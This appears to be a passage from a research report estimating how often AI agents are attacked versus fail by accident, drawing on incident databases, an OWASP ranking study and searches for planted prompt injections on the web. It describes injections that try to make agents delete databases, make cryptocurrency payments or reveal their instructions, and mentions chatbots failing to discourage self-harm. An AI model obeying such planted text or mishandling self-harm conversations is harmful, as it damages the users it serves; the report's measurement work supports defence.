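Mengesha and colleagues estimated that in 2024, chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in about 2.4 million conversations with American users. The AI Incident Database contained two matching incidents. The estimate may be much too high, because they applied OpenAI's failure rates on challenging conversations to all conversations about suicide or self-harm. But even if it were 1,000 times too high, the database would contain fewer than one in 1,000 of these conversations.

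Other biases make attacks look more common than they are. Researchers get credit for publishing new attacks, whether or not any criminal uses them. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies' own disclosures depend on how much they spend on detection and include harm they prevented. A company that watches its systems closely may therefore appear to have more attacks than one that doesn't.

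Missing cases could greatly change the balance between attacks and accidents. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends the economist Charles Manski's method for calculating the full range of results that the missing cases would allow. If half of all harmful agent incidents go unrecorded, the true share of attacks could be anywhere from about 7%, if none of the missing incidents had an attacker, to about 57%, if all of them did.

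For attacks to be as common as accidents, an accident would have to be about six times as likely as an attack to enter Wang and colleagues' collection. That seems possible for thefts that go unnoticed. It is less plausible for attacks that empty a wallet or wipe a disk, because the victim would notice the loss whether an attack or an accident caused it.

### Why so many recorded incidents are intentional

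Broader registers list many intentional incidents, but attacks on AI systems could still be scarce, because an incident can count as intentional without one. One classification published by the AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of AI, lists 560 unintentional incidents, 416 intentional ones and 12 others, so 42% are intentional. In this classification, "intentional" means only that the harm was an expected result of someone pursuing a goal.

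Many of the intentional cases are misuse. The same classification puts 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, including 193 cases of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. In a typical deepfake scam, the software makes the video its user asked for. Testing whether an outsider could trick the software would not predict such a scam, but testing whether it refuses such requests might.

Only 76 incidents come under privacy and security, the category that includes both attacks on AI systems and privacy leaks with no attacker. Even if all 76 were attacks, they would make up less than 8% of the total. The true number of attacks could be higher, since each incident gets only one category and some attacks may be categorized by the harm they caused.

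MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the same database. It shows that the share of incidents that are intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud and scams, while the share involving a lack of capability or robustness fell. Across all years in the tracker, about half of the incidents are intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that cases of malicious actors using AI have increased eightfold since 2022.

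Ordinary failures can become more common even as their share of recorded incidents falls. If total incidents grew from 100 to 300 while ordinary failures grew from 60 to 90, their share would halve even though their number rose by half. The register is also a poor basis for ranking AI systems. Booth notes that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, partly because news reports about a scam seldom identify the tool behind it.

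These trends depend on automated labels, which MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) checked against human judgement. Two experts separately classified ten incidents, then agreed on a final answer for each. Eight language models classified the same incidents. On the labels for cause, which include intent, every model matched the final answers more often than the experts had matched each other.

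That somewhat supports the intent figures, but ten incidents is a very small sample. MIT also combined intent with two other labels, including whether the harm occurred before or after deployment. Almost all recorded incidents occur after deployment, so that label was easy for the models to get right.

The experts agreed much less about how severe the harm was, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models did worst on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight models scored below chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five sets of labels, but the researchers had developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents used in this test. If experts can't agree on severity, these registers are a weak basis for checking forecasts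 of the worst incidents.

### Expert rankings and recorded weaknesses

Security experts rank prompt injection much higher than it ranks in the available data. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists the ten most important risks in language-model applications, with prompt injection at the top. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the expert vote behind the 2026 list with incident data. Lambros and Wilson both help lead the OWASP project.

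About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks. For the comparison, Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records and used three language models to sort them, which produced usable labels for 6,639. They then corrected the count for each risk using estimates of how often the labels were wrong. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.20, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The margin of error ran from −0.16 to 0.57, so the rankings may agree no better than chance. They differed most on five risks:

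| Risk | Experts' rank | Rank in the data (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4 to 18) |
| Planting false information in an agent's lasting memory | 4 | 16 (6 to 20) |
| Exploiting the interface between an agent and its tools | 7 | 16 (6 to 20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1 to 5) |
| Using language models as a weapon | 17 | 8 (3 to 15) |

Disclosure of sensitive information ranked near the top of both lists, and three of the narrower risks ranked near the bottom of both. The order in the data held when four language models relabelled a sample of the records, but three of the four had already helped sort the original corpus.

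Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low in the data because developers actively defend against it, so fewer attacks succeed. Their corpus can't test this, because about 95% of the labelled records come from databases of software vulnerabilities, which list weaknesses whether or not anyone exploited them. Prompt injection's rank of 12 therefore mostly reflects how often people report it as a vulnerability, not how often it causes harm. Misinformation's high rank comes largely from a much smaller set of 342 news-based records, many of them about deepfakes that could equally count as misuse.

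The sorting models also placed 2,394 records, more than a third of the total, outside the list of risks. These included facial recognition errors and discriminatory hiring tools, which cause harm but are not security weaknesses in a language model. A security ranking could match its own incident data perfectly and still miss these failures.

The labels are uncertain. One reviewer checked 1,200 records, and the reviewer's first judgements, made before seeing the models' answers, differed from those answers 75% of the time. Prompt injection stayed at the top of OWASP's final list because the expert vote carries three quarters of the weight.

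### Planted instructions on the web

Researchers can look for attempted attacks directly instead of waiting for victims to report them. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google's researchers searched for phrases such as "if you are an AI", used the Gemini model to judge intent, and checked the results by hand. They found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

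At that pace, the number would triple in a year. But Google published no absolute counts, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. It also didn't say whether it had adjusted for differences in snapshot size.

Google found many harmless pranks, as well as instructions meant to improve AI summaries or make assistants recommend a business. A few injections tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners. Google saw little use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025. This supports the suspicion that many published attacks have few or no criminal users, at least on the open web.

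Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published absolute counts. They searched 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 snapshot and found injections on 9,676 of them, or about one page in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections. Some had more than one purpose:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
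| Protecting personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Finding out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

In the Common Crawl pages, website operators had planted about 81% of the injections on their own sites. Khodayari and colleagues see the main conflict as between content owners and the automated tools that collect their content. Treating every injection as a criminal attack would greatly overestimate the number of criminals. But 157 injections were designed to make an AI system run harmful commands, such as deleting a database, and one of those could do more damage than thousands of requests for random numbers.

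Motives can be hard to judge even when a prompt injection targets sensitive information. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company sent agents prompts seeking local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud says it will stop. This was still prompt injection, even though a large company did it to combat abuse of its own service.

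Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the planted instructions work. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time, and that maximum came from smaller models reading a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model tell content from hidden text, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Published exploits also had a low success rate in Wang and colleagues' replications. Good defences therefore partly explain why there are few victims, as does a shortage of serious attempts.

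Neither search covers the places where a serious attacker might prefer to work. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and doesn't include private email or documents, and the Copilot attack arrived by email. Both searches also started from known phrases, so they would miss attacks that used new wording.

### Whether attempts are turning into harm

Later reports describe attempts with a clearer criminal purpose. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a month later criminals were developing tools for such attacks. These are signs of growing interest, but the hidden text does harm only if an agent makes the payment.

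So far, recorded accidents involving agents are growing faster than recorded attacks. Wang and colleagues' collection contains 13 reports without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026. Over the same two periods, the number with an attacker grew only from 50 to 59. Most of the reports with an attacker are demonstrations, so their growth may reflect more research rather than more crime. The rise in accidents could reflect wider use of agents or more press coverage, so it doesn't show that agents have become more error-prone.

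Threat reports, in which developers and security companies describe attackers they have detected, are another source of evidence. Wang and colleagues found 10 campaigns against agents in such reports. Other disclosures are mainly about misuse. In November 2025, for instance, Anthropic announced that it had intercepted a large cyberattack in which the attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code. They used the agent against other targets, so the case is little evidence of how often outsiders trick an agent into harming its own user. Threat reports also cover only what a company detected and chose to publish, so a year with few reported attacks might reflect either fewer attacks or less monitoring.

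Google expects prompt injection to grow in scale and sophistication. More capable agents are more valuable targets, and attackers can use AI to automate their work, so they can make each attempt with less effort. Google's forecast fits the earlier argument that attackers adapt to incentives, but it is still a forecast, and Google's measurement covers only three months.

More attempts do not necessarily mean more harm, because the success rate may fall. If attempts triple in a year, the number of successful attacks stays the same if the success rate falls by two thirds, but rises by 50% if the rate only halves. Google measured the growth in attempts on public pages, while Khodayari and colleagues measured the success rate at one time. Without attempt counts and success rates over the same period, nobody can calculate how many more attacks are succeeding.

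### What data would settle the question

Companies that run agents could collect the missing figures. They would log every planted instruction their filters catch, and search a random sample of everything else the agents read for instructions the filters missed. For each one, they would record whether the agent obeyed and whether any harm followed. The number of planted instructions divided by the number of tasks would give the attempt rate, and successes divided by attempts would give the success rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* similarly recommends recording near misses and using companies' own audit data. It points to aviation, which has a mature system for reporting near misses in confidence.

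Planted secrets like those in the Dragos study could help estimate how many thefts go unnoticed. If thieves used 50 fake credentials and the companies responsible for them detected only 5 of the thefts, about 90% of such thefts would be going unnoticed. The estimate would leave out thieves who never use what they steal, because a planted secret reveals a theft only when someone uses it.

Comparing two registers can also show how many attacks both have missed. Suppose one lists 100 attacks, another lists 80, and 20 appear in both. The second register contains a fifth of the first one's attacks. If the two are independent, its 80 attacks should also be about a fifth of all attacks, which would make the total about 400. But Mengesha and colleagues think the two largest AI incident databases draw on many of the same sources. Shared sources would increase the overlap, so the method would underestimate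 the total.

Interpreting incident counts depends as much on exposure, the number of opportunities for failure, as on how complete the records are. In their self-harm example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million. The estimated failure rate therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, even though the number of failures grew. When the researchers tried the same method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they couldn't determine the trend because "attackers declare nothing, and failed attacks go unreported".

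Mandatory reporting could supply some of this information, but the existing laws are narrow. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting laws only in the European Union, California and New York, and New York's does not take effect until 2027. The two state laws cover only a few leading developers and the most serious incidents, and none of the three laws requires authorities to publish the reports. Ezell and colleagues note that under a draft of the EU's code of practice, developers would report the chain of events and root cause of each serious incident, which would help to separate attacks from accidents.

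Reports of serious incidents would still leave out failed attacks and the number of tasks. California's new rules for automated vehicles, which require companies to report mileage as well as crashes, are a better model. A similar rule for agents would require companies to report tasks completed and attacks detected, using common definitions. The number of recorded attacks would probably jump when the rule took effect, even if attackers changed nothing, so comparisons over time would have to start after that date.
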